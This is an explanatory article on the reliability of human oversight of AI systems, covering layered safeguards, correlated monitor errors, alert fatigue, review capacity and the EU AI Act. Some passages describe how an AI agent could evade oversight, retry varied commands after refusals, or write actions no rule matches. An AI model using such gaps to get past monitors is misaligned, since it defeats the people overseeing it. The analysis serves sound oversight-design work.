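# How reliable are human-designed oversight procedures for AI systems in large organisations?

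## What oversight procedures are and where they can fail

An oversight procedure is a rule or routine that people design for checking, approving, blocking or stopping what an AI system does. For example, a hospital may require a radiologist to sign every scan report that software drafts, a benefits office may have a clerk confirm each debt notice before it goes out, and a company may put its chatbot behind a filter. Large organisations usually run several procedures at once. Each individual barrier, whether a person, a rule or an automatic filter, is called a safeguard.

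Oversight procedures are older than AI, and most of the vocabulary for their failures comes from aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Their reliability matters more now because AI systems produce much of the code, text and casework that staff have to check. Many of these systems are also agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a small misreading by an agent can change data, alter permissions or start a process that nobody can reverse, whereas a text generator would only have produced a wrong sentence.

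The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an organisation installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to check that it is working. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, repeats her argument in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

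Human-designed oversight procedures include automatic filters. A classifier, which labels text or actions as permitted or harmful, may block a request in milliseconds with nobody watching, but people chose which systems it runs on, what score triggers a block, what goes into the log and who reads it. In *Human error*, a short paper for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) treats alarms and automatic shutdowns as defences alongside people and paperwork, and traces lasting weaknesses in defences to designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. On this view, if a filter never ran on one server, that is a human failure, even if nobody was involved when the harm occurred.

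### Who oversees what

The fullest recent account of the roles in human oversight is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. The paper defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a customer happening to spot an error does not count as oversight. The paper judges effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Its definition treats software as optional support, so it is narrower than "oversight procedure", which also covers a filter running alone.

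One framework separates the task from its oversight and splits oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist who corrects the report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A developer who tracks accuracy drift over many scans and eventually retrains the model works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer who uses patients' reports to demand retraining works in the compliance layer. One person can hold more than one role, so the radiologist can both use the tool and oversee it.

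Every layer runs the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches the overseers and they notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action they can still take in time. If any of these is missing, the loop achieves nothing, even though the formal oversight structure is unchanged. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight, their main subject, may be infeasible where many AI agents interact.

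*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Germany's federal information security office, maps the data flows in a similar arrangement. Overseers receive operating data from the AI system, decision support from their own software, complaints from users and instructions from superiors. Someone who wants to defeat the oversight can attack any of these channels, by technical means or by bribing or threatening the overseer. The paper lists a sufficiently powerful AI agent that tries to evade oversight as a possible attacker.

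### One change on its way through a bank

At a hypothetical bank, an AI agent maintains the payments software. An engineer asks the agent to speed up a slow test, and it proposes a change that would copy real customer records onto a poorly protected test server.

The first safeguard is a policy team's rule that a person must approve any change "affecting customer data". The team had the live database in mind, and it is unclear whether the rule covers copying records to a test server. Vague rules like this are common. The EDPS finds that many organisations deploy automated systems without clear guidance on when staff should step in, which leaves operators unsure whether they may challenge an output.

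Next, an engineer configures the classifier that should flag risky changes. She turns it on for the main code but not for the test tools, because it slowed them down. To save storage, she logs only the changes it blocks. The agent's proposal now passes without a flag, and nobody can later count how many others did the same. Even a skilled reviewer cannot make up for this, because the information never reaches them.

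Suppose a monitor, a second automatic system that reads the agent's actions and raises alerts, gives the change a medium risk score. A reviewer opens it with forty others waiting. She may miss the line that copies the records, or see it and assume the records are artificial test data. Long stretches of passive watching make both mistakes more likely, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to such work.

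An overseer who is uneasy can escalate, which means passing the warning to someone with the authority to act on it. This can fail if, for example, the warning goes to an inbox that two teams share and each team leaves it to the other. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where two people had formal oversight duties but neither was clearly responsible for the decision. In other organisations, the overseer has formal authority but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers could override the result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

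Finally, a manager with a two-line summary and a release date makes the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, is a real and much worse example of failure at this step. Staff formally had to validate the debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

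### Slips, mistakes, violations and the flaws behind them

The people at the bank fail in different ways, which need different remedies. Reason's terms, which safety regulators have since adopted, classify the failures as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Example from AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A person intends the right action and performs another | A reviewer means to reject an agent's change and clicks "approve" |
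| Lapse | A person forgets a step | An engineer turns a filter off for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on |
| Mistake | A person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong | A reviewer lets an agent delete files in the false belief that a backup exists |
| Violation | A person knowingly departs from the rule | A team approves changes in batches, unopened, to meet a deadline |
| Active failure | An unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system | The reviewer approves the copying of customer records |
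| Latent condition | A flaw that lies unnoticed until another event exposes it | The filter has never covered the test tools |

These categories overlap, because slips, lapses, mistakes and violations can all be active failures. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to practised people on familiar tasks, but that better design can make them rarer. Training does help prevent mistakes. Violations are rarely malicious. People usually commit them to get the job done, often under rules that do not work in practice. A bank that responds to every incident with another course for its reviewers is therefore addressing mistakes but not the other kinds of failure.

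A hospital case in the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), an influential American report on medical error, shows how active failures and latent conditions combine. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three drug pumps for a heart procedure, one of them a slightly unfamiliar model. The anaesthetist normally checked the pumps, but that morning he was running late from another operation, and he only glanced at them and accepted the nurse's report. During surgery one pump let the drug flow freely and the patient received an overdose, though he recovered. Retraining the nurse, the obvious response, would have left in place the crowded schedule, the mixed equipment and the lack of any standard checklist between nurse and anaesthetist. The anaesthetist's glance is the part of the case most relevant to AI, because a qualified person carried out the check but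 had almost no chance of finding a fault.

James Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Each slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

Chance seems to be at most a partial explanation for why the holes in AI safeguards line up. People often read the Swiss cheese model as being about chance, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article that questions the metaphor, summarises it as holes that open at random and align by chance. But Reason also wrote that latent conditions create long-lasting holes, and a single decision can put a hole in several slices at once. If the bank's classifier, its monitor and the reviewer's screen all draw on the same log, and the log leaves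 out the test tools, all three will miss them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. How much protection extra layers add depends heavily on how common such failures are.

### Omissions, misses, false alarms and escapes

An error of omission is a failure to do something necessary, such as skipping a step. An error of commission is a wrong action, such as doing a step out of order. Research on automation uses these terms in a narrower sense that fits AI review better. It links them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or its silence, without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Under that definition, a person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine failed to detect it, and a commission error by wrongly following the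 machine's advice. At the bank, the reviewer makes an omission error if she never opens a change because the monitor raised no alert, and a commission error if she approves it because the agent's own summary describes it as safe. Experiments have measured both kinds of error, and an organisation has to guard against them separately, since a better alarm doesn't help a reviewer who trusts the agent's summary.

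Counting failures requires three more terms. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a check lets through. A false alarm is a warning about something harmless. An escape is a harmful output or action that passes every safeguard meant to stop it.

Suppose the bank's agents propose 1,000 changes in a week and ten of them are harmful. Reviewers stop eight, so their miss rate is 20%. They also flag 50 of the 990 harmless changes. If a later automatic test catches one of the two harmful changes the reviewers missed, the other escapes both checks.

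The check in this example raises false alarms on only about 5% of harmless changes, but 50 of the 58 warnings the manager receives are false. After some weeks of that, people stop reading warnings carefully, which is called alert fatigue. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a nurse who receives the third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable, after dozens of false ones over the preceding weeks, and dismisses it by reflex. The bank can reduce false alarms by making its check less sensitive, but the check will then miss more harmful changes. Unless the quality of the evidence improves, no setting avoids both problems.

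The bank knows about the nine harmful changes it stopped, but it won't know about the one that got through until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then. Its records therefore give it a count of catches but no miss rate, because calculating that rate requires the total number of harmful changes, including those the reviewers missed. A month with few catches could mean that the agents behaved well or that the reviewers had stopped looking. This problem affects nearly all the evidence on this subject.

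### What European law asks of overseers

The most prominent legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as AI that sorts job applications, scores exams or credit, identifies people remotely by their biometric data, or serves as a safety component in transport or surgery. An agent that writes a company's software is not covered just because it is an agent.

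The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, puts the duty first on the provider, the firm that supplies the system. The provider must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
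- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used as instructed. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months in most cases.

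None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated on 21 October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. By that update, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

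Even once the duties apply, they concern what overseers are able to do, and neither article sets a maximum miss rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the awareness clause, arguing that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The bank's reviewer, for example, could be told that she may over-trust the agent and still have just as many cases to review.

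The EDPS, in a report that expressly offers no legal interpretation, defines oversight more by its results. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible good influence on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The two definitions largely overlap, and under both, having a reviewer present is not enough. Drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS adds four conditions: the system lets overseers intervene, they have the information to judge its decisions, they are free to override it, and they intend to protect the people it affects.

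Oversight can fail because overseers have no power to override the system, as it did in Britain's exam grading in 2020. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. For systems that only make recommendations, the EDPS proposes that if staff rely heavily on them, the organisation should design its oversight as though the system were making the decisions by itself.

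## Probability models of layers, workforce size and review capacity

An organisation can work out what its escapes depend on even if it cannot count them. Four short formulas cover the number of safeguards, the number of people, the hours available for review and the rarity of the harm. Most of the worked examples use the hypothetical bank from earlier, and all inputs are invented except those that come from a named study.

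### Layers and shared faults

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two safeguards. If the two fail independently, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and the share of harmful cases that passes both is

escape rate = m₁ × m₂

Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful changes would together let 1% through. Chemical engineers do the same multiplication in layer of protection analysis, where they multiply how often a dangerous event arises by each layer's probability of failure. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) applies this method to people working alongside automated controls. If the bank's agents propose ten harmful changes a week, or 520 a year, the two layers would let about five a year through.

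Multiplying failure probabilities makes extra layers look very effective. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether AI safety methods share weaknesses, gives the standard example of ten methods that each fail independently one time in ten, so that all ten fail together one time in ten billion.

Common-cause failures break this arithmetic. The simplest correction uses a number that reliability engineers call the beta factor. Let both layers have the same miss rate m, and let β be the share of each layer's misses that comes from a fault they have in common. Each layer then misses (1 − β)m for its own reasons, and the two miss βm together:

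escape rate ≈ (1 − β)² × m² + β × m

With m = 10% and β = 0.2, the escape rate is 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2.6%, instead of the 1% expected if the layers failed independently. The bank would have nearly 14 escapes a year instead of five, and three-quarters of them would come from the shared fault, such as a log that leaves out the test tools. Adding a third layer that reads the same log would lower the escape rate only to 2.05%. Ten such layers would still let 2% through, compared with one in ten billion if they failed independently. With only two layers, halving β would lower the rate to 1.8%, and halving both miss rates instead would lower it to 1.2%.

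Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact version for two checkers with different miss rates. It uses the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two checkers always fail on the same cases:

escape rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The escape rate, the share of errors that both checkers miss, cannot exceed the miss rate of the better checker. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, for example, it is 0.5% if the checkers miss errors independently and 5% at worst.

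Correlation between checkers' misses increases the escape rate by a larger factor when each checker is more reliable. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.2, the share of errors that escapes both is about 13%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. If each misses only 1%, the same correlation raises the escape rate from 0.01% to 0.2%, roughly twentyfold. An organisation with strong individual safeguards can therefore greatly underestimate its escape rate by assuming that they are independent.

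### How far real checkers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication rule on 560 agent actions that a safe system should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. Yang also paired a judge with 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on their own. That pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would produce them. By this measure, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge to 1.8 to 2.1.

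This is good evidence for combining different kinds of safeguard, but it has limits. Yang detected no coupling between rules and judges, which is weaker than establishing independence, and nobody was trying to get around the rules. On actions involving cloud services, which the rules did not target, the rule layer missed 53%, so a safeguard can fail independently of the others and still be poor. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, which an organisation testing its safeguards one at a time would have recorded as progress, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had let through.

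Larger panels of AI judges run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from a test of textual reasoning. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. People's judgements are also correlated, but seem to be less so. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of items. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors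 of three AI models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people.

Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Buying the second checker from another company may achieve little. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The individual error rates were high enough that the m₁m₂ term still accounted for about half of the joint errors.

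Redundancy is still useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately from one specification wrote programs that tended to fail on the same inputs. This time, AI coding agents wrote the 48 programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. But a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The bank's vague rule about customer data could likewise cause every reviewer to misjudge the same change.

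Nuclear engineers have long had to model this kind of dependence in people, since an operator who has misread a situation will probably get the next step wrong too. Their standard method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), dates from 1983. It takes k, the chance of an error on the later task if the tasks were independent, and raises it to a + (1 − a)k once the earlier task has gone wrong. The weight a, called the degree of dependence, has five settings. Applied to two checks that each miss 10%, they give:

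| Dependence | a | Chance that the second check misses after the first has missed | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | 5% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 50% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The choice of row changes the result tenfold, and there is little evidence for the values in the rows. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values and itself recommended revising them, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of tasks. Each estimate is based on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 students, and every pair in the published examples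 had at least one joint failure, which pushes the estimates up. Even so, the estimates don't support assuming by default that a second human check is independent.

### More people, more errors and more chances to catch them

Let p be the chance that one person makes a serious error in a year, for example by switching off a filter and leaving it off, and let N be the number of people who could do so. If their errors are independent, then

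chance of at least one serious error = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person's chance of making a serious error in a year is p = 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one such error that year is about 1% among 100 people, 39% among 5,000 and 99% among 50,000, the size of a very large contractor pool. The expected number of errors a year among N people is N × p, which gives 0.01, 0.5 and 5. The largest of these organisations should therefore plan for a serious error every few months, even though nearly everyone who works there will never make one in their career.

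Large organisations are not necessarily more careless. They also do more work, so their risk per task may be no higher, and they can afford tools that lower p. With p at one in a million, the chance for 50,000 people falls to about 5%.

In practice, p varies widely between people and tasks. The general formula replaces (1 − p)^N with the product of each person's (1 − p), the form that Ron and colleagues use for programs with different failure rates. When the individual chances are small, the chance of at least one error depends almost entirely on their sum. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 people have permission to change any filter and each has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious error, while the other 4,950 each have a chance of about 1 in 20,000. The chance of at least one error is still 39%, but half of the expected errors now come from 1% of the staff. Taking permissions away from most of the 50 would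 be a better use of money than training everyone.

Different people's errors can also share a cause. If a misleading instruction causes ten people to make an error at once, the same average of 0.5 errors a year means one batch of ten errors every 20 years. The chance of any error in a given year drops from 39% to about 5%, but each failure involves ten people. Thousands of copies of one AI model behave more like this than like a varied workforce, because all the copies share the same flaws.

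AI agents can also try again after a failure. If each of n independent attempts at a harmful action has a chance e of getting past every safeguard, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e = 2.6%, the escape rate of the two linked layers, the chance is about 50% after 26 attempts and 93% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. A fixed rule that blocks a command once will block the identical command every time, so repeating it gains nothing. An agent that varies its commands in response to each refusal could do better than the formula predicts. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

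The organisation largely controls n, unlike most of the quantities here. If the first block suspends the agent until a person has investigated, the agent gets one try and its chance stays at 2.6%. If the agent only receives an error message and carries on, every block gives it another try.

Larger numbers can also help oversight, because more people may notice that something is wrong. If each of n people who see a harmful change has an independent chance c of catching it, then

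chance that someone catches it = 1 − (1 − c)^n

With c = 30%, five people would catch 83% of harmful changes and ten would catch 97%.

Extra reviewers add their full benefit only if each person looks as hard as they would alone. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people in a group to do less because each expects someone else to act. Suppose that ten reviewers share a queue and each relies so heavily on the other nine that c, the chance of one reviewer catching a problem, falls from 30% to 3%. Together they would catch 26% of problems, less than the 30% that one reviewer working alone would catch. This is an extreme case. If c fell only to 10%, the ten would still catch 65%, so diffusion has to be severe before extra reviewers do harm. More often, the organisation will pay for ten reviewers and catch only about as many problems as three fully attentive reviewers would.

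Knowledge that stays within one team has a similar effect. If only two of the ten reviewers know that the test server is poorly protected, the other eight cannot recognise the problem. Even with c back at 30% for those two, the group catches only 51% of such problems. Telling the other eight about the server would help, but sending the change to ten more people from other departments would not.

### Output that nobody has time to read

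All the formulas so far assume that the checkers see the harmful item. Let H be the staff hours available for review each week, V the number of items and t the minutes that a proper review takes. The share of output that people can read is

r = 60H / (V × t), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose that the bank has five reviewers with 30 hours a week each for this work, that a change takes nine minutes and that one change in 100 is harmful. Reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes they read. At 1,000 changes a week they can just read everything. If the agents produce more and the bank hires nobody, the result is:

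| Changes per week | Share read | Harmful changes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 8 | 92 |

The reviewers catch eight harmful changes a week in every row, so a manager who tracks only catches would see nothing unusual while misses rose from two to 92. At the highest volume, raising the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 95% would add only one or two catches a week, whereas doubling their hours would add eight. The bank would need 50 reviewers to read every change at that volume.

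Reviewers under this pressure may skim everything instead of reading a sample properly. Whether that catches more harm depends on how quickly they find problems during the nine-minute review. If a reviewer finds the same fraction of the remaining harm each minute, halving the time lowers the catch rate from 80% to about 55%. At 2,000 changes a week, skimming them all is then better than reading half of them properly, which catches 40%. But if a reviewer needs four minutes just to understand a change, a review of four and a half minutes leaves only half a minute for scrutiny, and the catch rate drops to about 15%. Code and legal casework are probably closer to the second case, though that is a guess, not a result from the model.

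The usual solution is to use a monitor to choose which changes people review. If the 1,000 changes that the monitor ranks as riskiest, out of 10,000, contain 70 of the 100 harmful ones, reviewers with the same 150 hours would catch 56 instead of 8.

The way a monitor and human reviewers are combined also affects how many harmful changes escape. Suppose that the monitor detects 90% of harmful changes and reviewers catch 80% of those that reach them. If the monitor blocks what it detects and reviewers independently read all the rest, only 10% × 20%, or 2%, escapes. If the reviewers decide every case but read only what the monitor flags, a harmful change is stopped only when both the monitor and the reviewers catch it. They then stop 90% × 80%, or 72%, and 28% escapes. The bank has a monitor and a human review in both arrangements, so an organisation chart might not show the difference.

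Counting escalations as catches hides this problem. One of the judges in Yang's tests often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every such answer counted as a catch and 9.8% if none did. The right figure depends on whether people have time to review these cases, and Yang had no data on that.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are harmful. Let d be the share of harmful items that a monitor detects, and f the share of harmless items on which it raises a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alerts that are real is

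share of alerts that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If a monitor detects 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1 in every 10,000 items is harmful, then in a million items it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.9% of the alerts are real, so a reviewer has to review about 112 alerts, on average, to find one harmful item.

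People who hear that a monitor is "99% accurate" rarely expect most of its alarms to be false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson (1999) examined this problem in systems that detect computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering detection from 100% to 70% would reduce that share only from 66% to 58%. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. In the earlier example of a million items, perfect detection would leave that share at about 1%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would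 raise it to 8%.

This arithmetic largely explains alert fatigue. A reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. If she handles 20 a day, she sees a real one about once every six working days, and if she wrongly dismisses it, the mistake may not show for months. She therefore learns from experience to dismiss alerts. Axelsson expected a lone security officer to learn to ignore all alarms even when there were few enough to investigate every one. If that is right, hiring more reviewers will not cure alert fatigue, because each of them will still see the same share of real alerts. And if reviewers come to open only one alert in ten, the bank will catch about nine of the 100 harmful items, even though the monitor still detects 90% in tests.

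Attackers can take advantage of frequent false alarms. Axelsson mentions long-standing security lore that the best time to get around an ordinary alarm system is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

The organisation then faces a dilemma that *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes for computer security: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The organisation could have a second automatic check confirm each alert before a person sees it. If that check has the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, and errs independently, it passes on 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so 45% of what reviewers see is real. It also misses nine more real cases. This result again depends on independence, and an odd but harmless change that triggers a false alarm in one check may well trigger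 one in the other.

When any layer can raise an alarm on its own, adding layers reduces misses but increases false alarms. Four layers that each independently flag 1% of harmless items will together flag about 4%, so a smaller share of alarms may be real.

Growth in volume can make review harder. Axelsson predicted that faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions, which lowers b. If AI agents produce ten times as much harmless work and no more harm, the share of alerts that are real falls from 0.9% to 0.09%. If harm also grows tenfold, the share stays the same, but reviewers have ten times as many alerts to check.

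### Putting real numbers in

Models like these are better at comparing options than at predicting how much harm will escape. With miss rates from 5% to 20% and β from 0.05 to 0.5, the formula for two layers gives escape rates from 0.5% to 11%, and few organisations could rule out either end. Even the ranking of options can change with β. At β = 0.2, a third layer was the weakest of the three improvements to the bank's safeguards, but at β = 0.01 it would be the best, cutting escapes by about four-fifths. An organisation deciding whether to add a layer therefore needs at least a rough value for β, which it cannot get by testing each safeguard on its own.

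Measuring the joint escape rate directly takes many cases. If testers put n harmful cases through all the safeguards and none escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an escape, and showing 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. In one of Yang's three collections, the rules and a judge never missed the same case in 129 attempts, but a true rate of 2% could also produce that result.

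In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that risk assessors in older industries often round probabilities to the nearest power of ten. They usually base those figures on years or decades of failure data, whereas the leading AI companies have benchmarks.

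Latent conditions ("hidden failures" in the essay) are a problem for every formula here, because a miss rate measured on a working safeguard leaves out the time when it is not working. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful changes when it is on, but someone switches it off for maintenance and nobody notices for five weeks of the year. Its average miss rate for the year is then about 14%, nearly three times the rate measured while it was working.

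## Error rates and accident records from older hazardous industries

The formulas for layers and workforces need error rates as inputs, and engineers in nuclear and chemical plants were estimating such rates for people long before there were AI systems to check. In their discipline, human reliability analysis, analysts break a job into tasks and estimate a human error probability for each one, which is the chance that a person performs the task wrongly on one occasion. They rarely have a count of errors on the exact task, so they usually start from a general rate for that kind of work and adjust it for the conditions.

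### One calculation with HEART

One of the quickest methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the human factors specialist Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. It lists nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error rate, and 38 "error producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. For every condition present, the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies, from 0 to 1. Then

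human error probability = nominal rate × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1], with one bracket for each condition

When the reviewer at the hypothetical bank opens an agent's change with forty others waiting, an analyst might class her work as a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the method's tables in full, and they give this type of task a nominal error rate of 0.09. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors can multiply that rate by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 0.4 of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5 and the error rate is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45, which means the reviewer would get nearly half of these changes wrong.

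The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on two judgements:

| Type of task | Nominal rate | Proportion of time shortage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly simple, done rapidly | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Routine and highly practised | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Complex, needing high skill | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

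Aghaei and colleagues complain that HEART gives analysts no concrete help in choosing the proportion. The 0.45 also includes some double counting, since "done rapidly" is already part of the task type. The formula can also give a probability above 1. If the bank also has no independent check on the reviewer, applying that condition's multiplier of 3 in full would give an error probability of 1.35.

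Another of HEART's task types covers a person who responds to a system's commands with the help of an automated supervisor that interprets the situation accurately. Its nominal error rate is 0.00002, which is 4,500 times lower than the rate for the hurried simple task. The task resembles AI review, but an analyst who used this rate for AI review would be assuming that the AI is right, when the reviewer's job is to find out whether it is.

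HEART's numbers have held up fairly well against later research. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through some 25,000 papers, abstracts and web sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, including the factor of 11 for time pressure, revised six and added two, one of them a factor of up to 4 for distraction. However, Williams was reviewing his own method, and the pair kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it. They kept the factor of 1.4 for work with little intrinsic meaning for the second reason, and they say it needs research because technology is making some jobs more boring.

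The nuclear industry assumes that people checking someone else's work miss more errors than many organisations would expect. A NASA review of methods reprints the table from ASEP, a shortened version of the THERP method. Under moderately high stress, a checker fails to catch an error in a step-by-step task 20% of the time. The figure is 50% for tasks that demand divided attention, or under extreme stress. In theory, it should have been higher when both conditions applied, perhaps 75%, but the method's designers thought that too pessimistic. These are planning assumptions for control-room emergencies, so they should not be used in a model of code review without adjustment. However, they suggest that the 10% miss rates in the earlier examples were optimistic for a reviewer under pressure.

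### Testing the analysts against simulator crews

One set of tests checked estimates from HEART, THERP and a third method against known error rates. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a study of medication errors, reports that their average precision was 72%. Precision in this field conventionally means the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, so even in this fairly favourable result, more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

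*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports a harder test that used real operators. Fourteen licensed crews handled emergencies in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how often crews would fail at each critical action. The analysts did not know how the crews had done, and the staff who scored the crews did not know the predictions.

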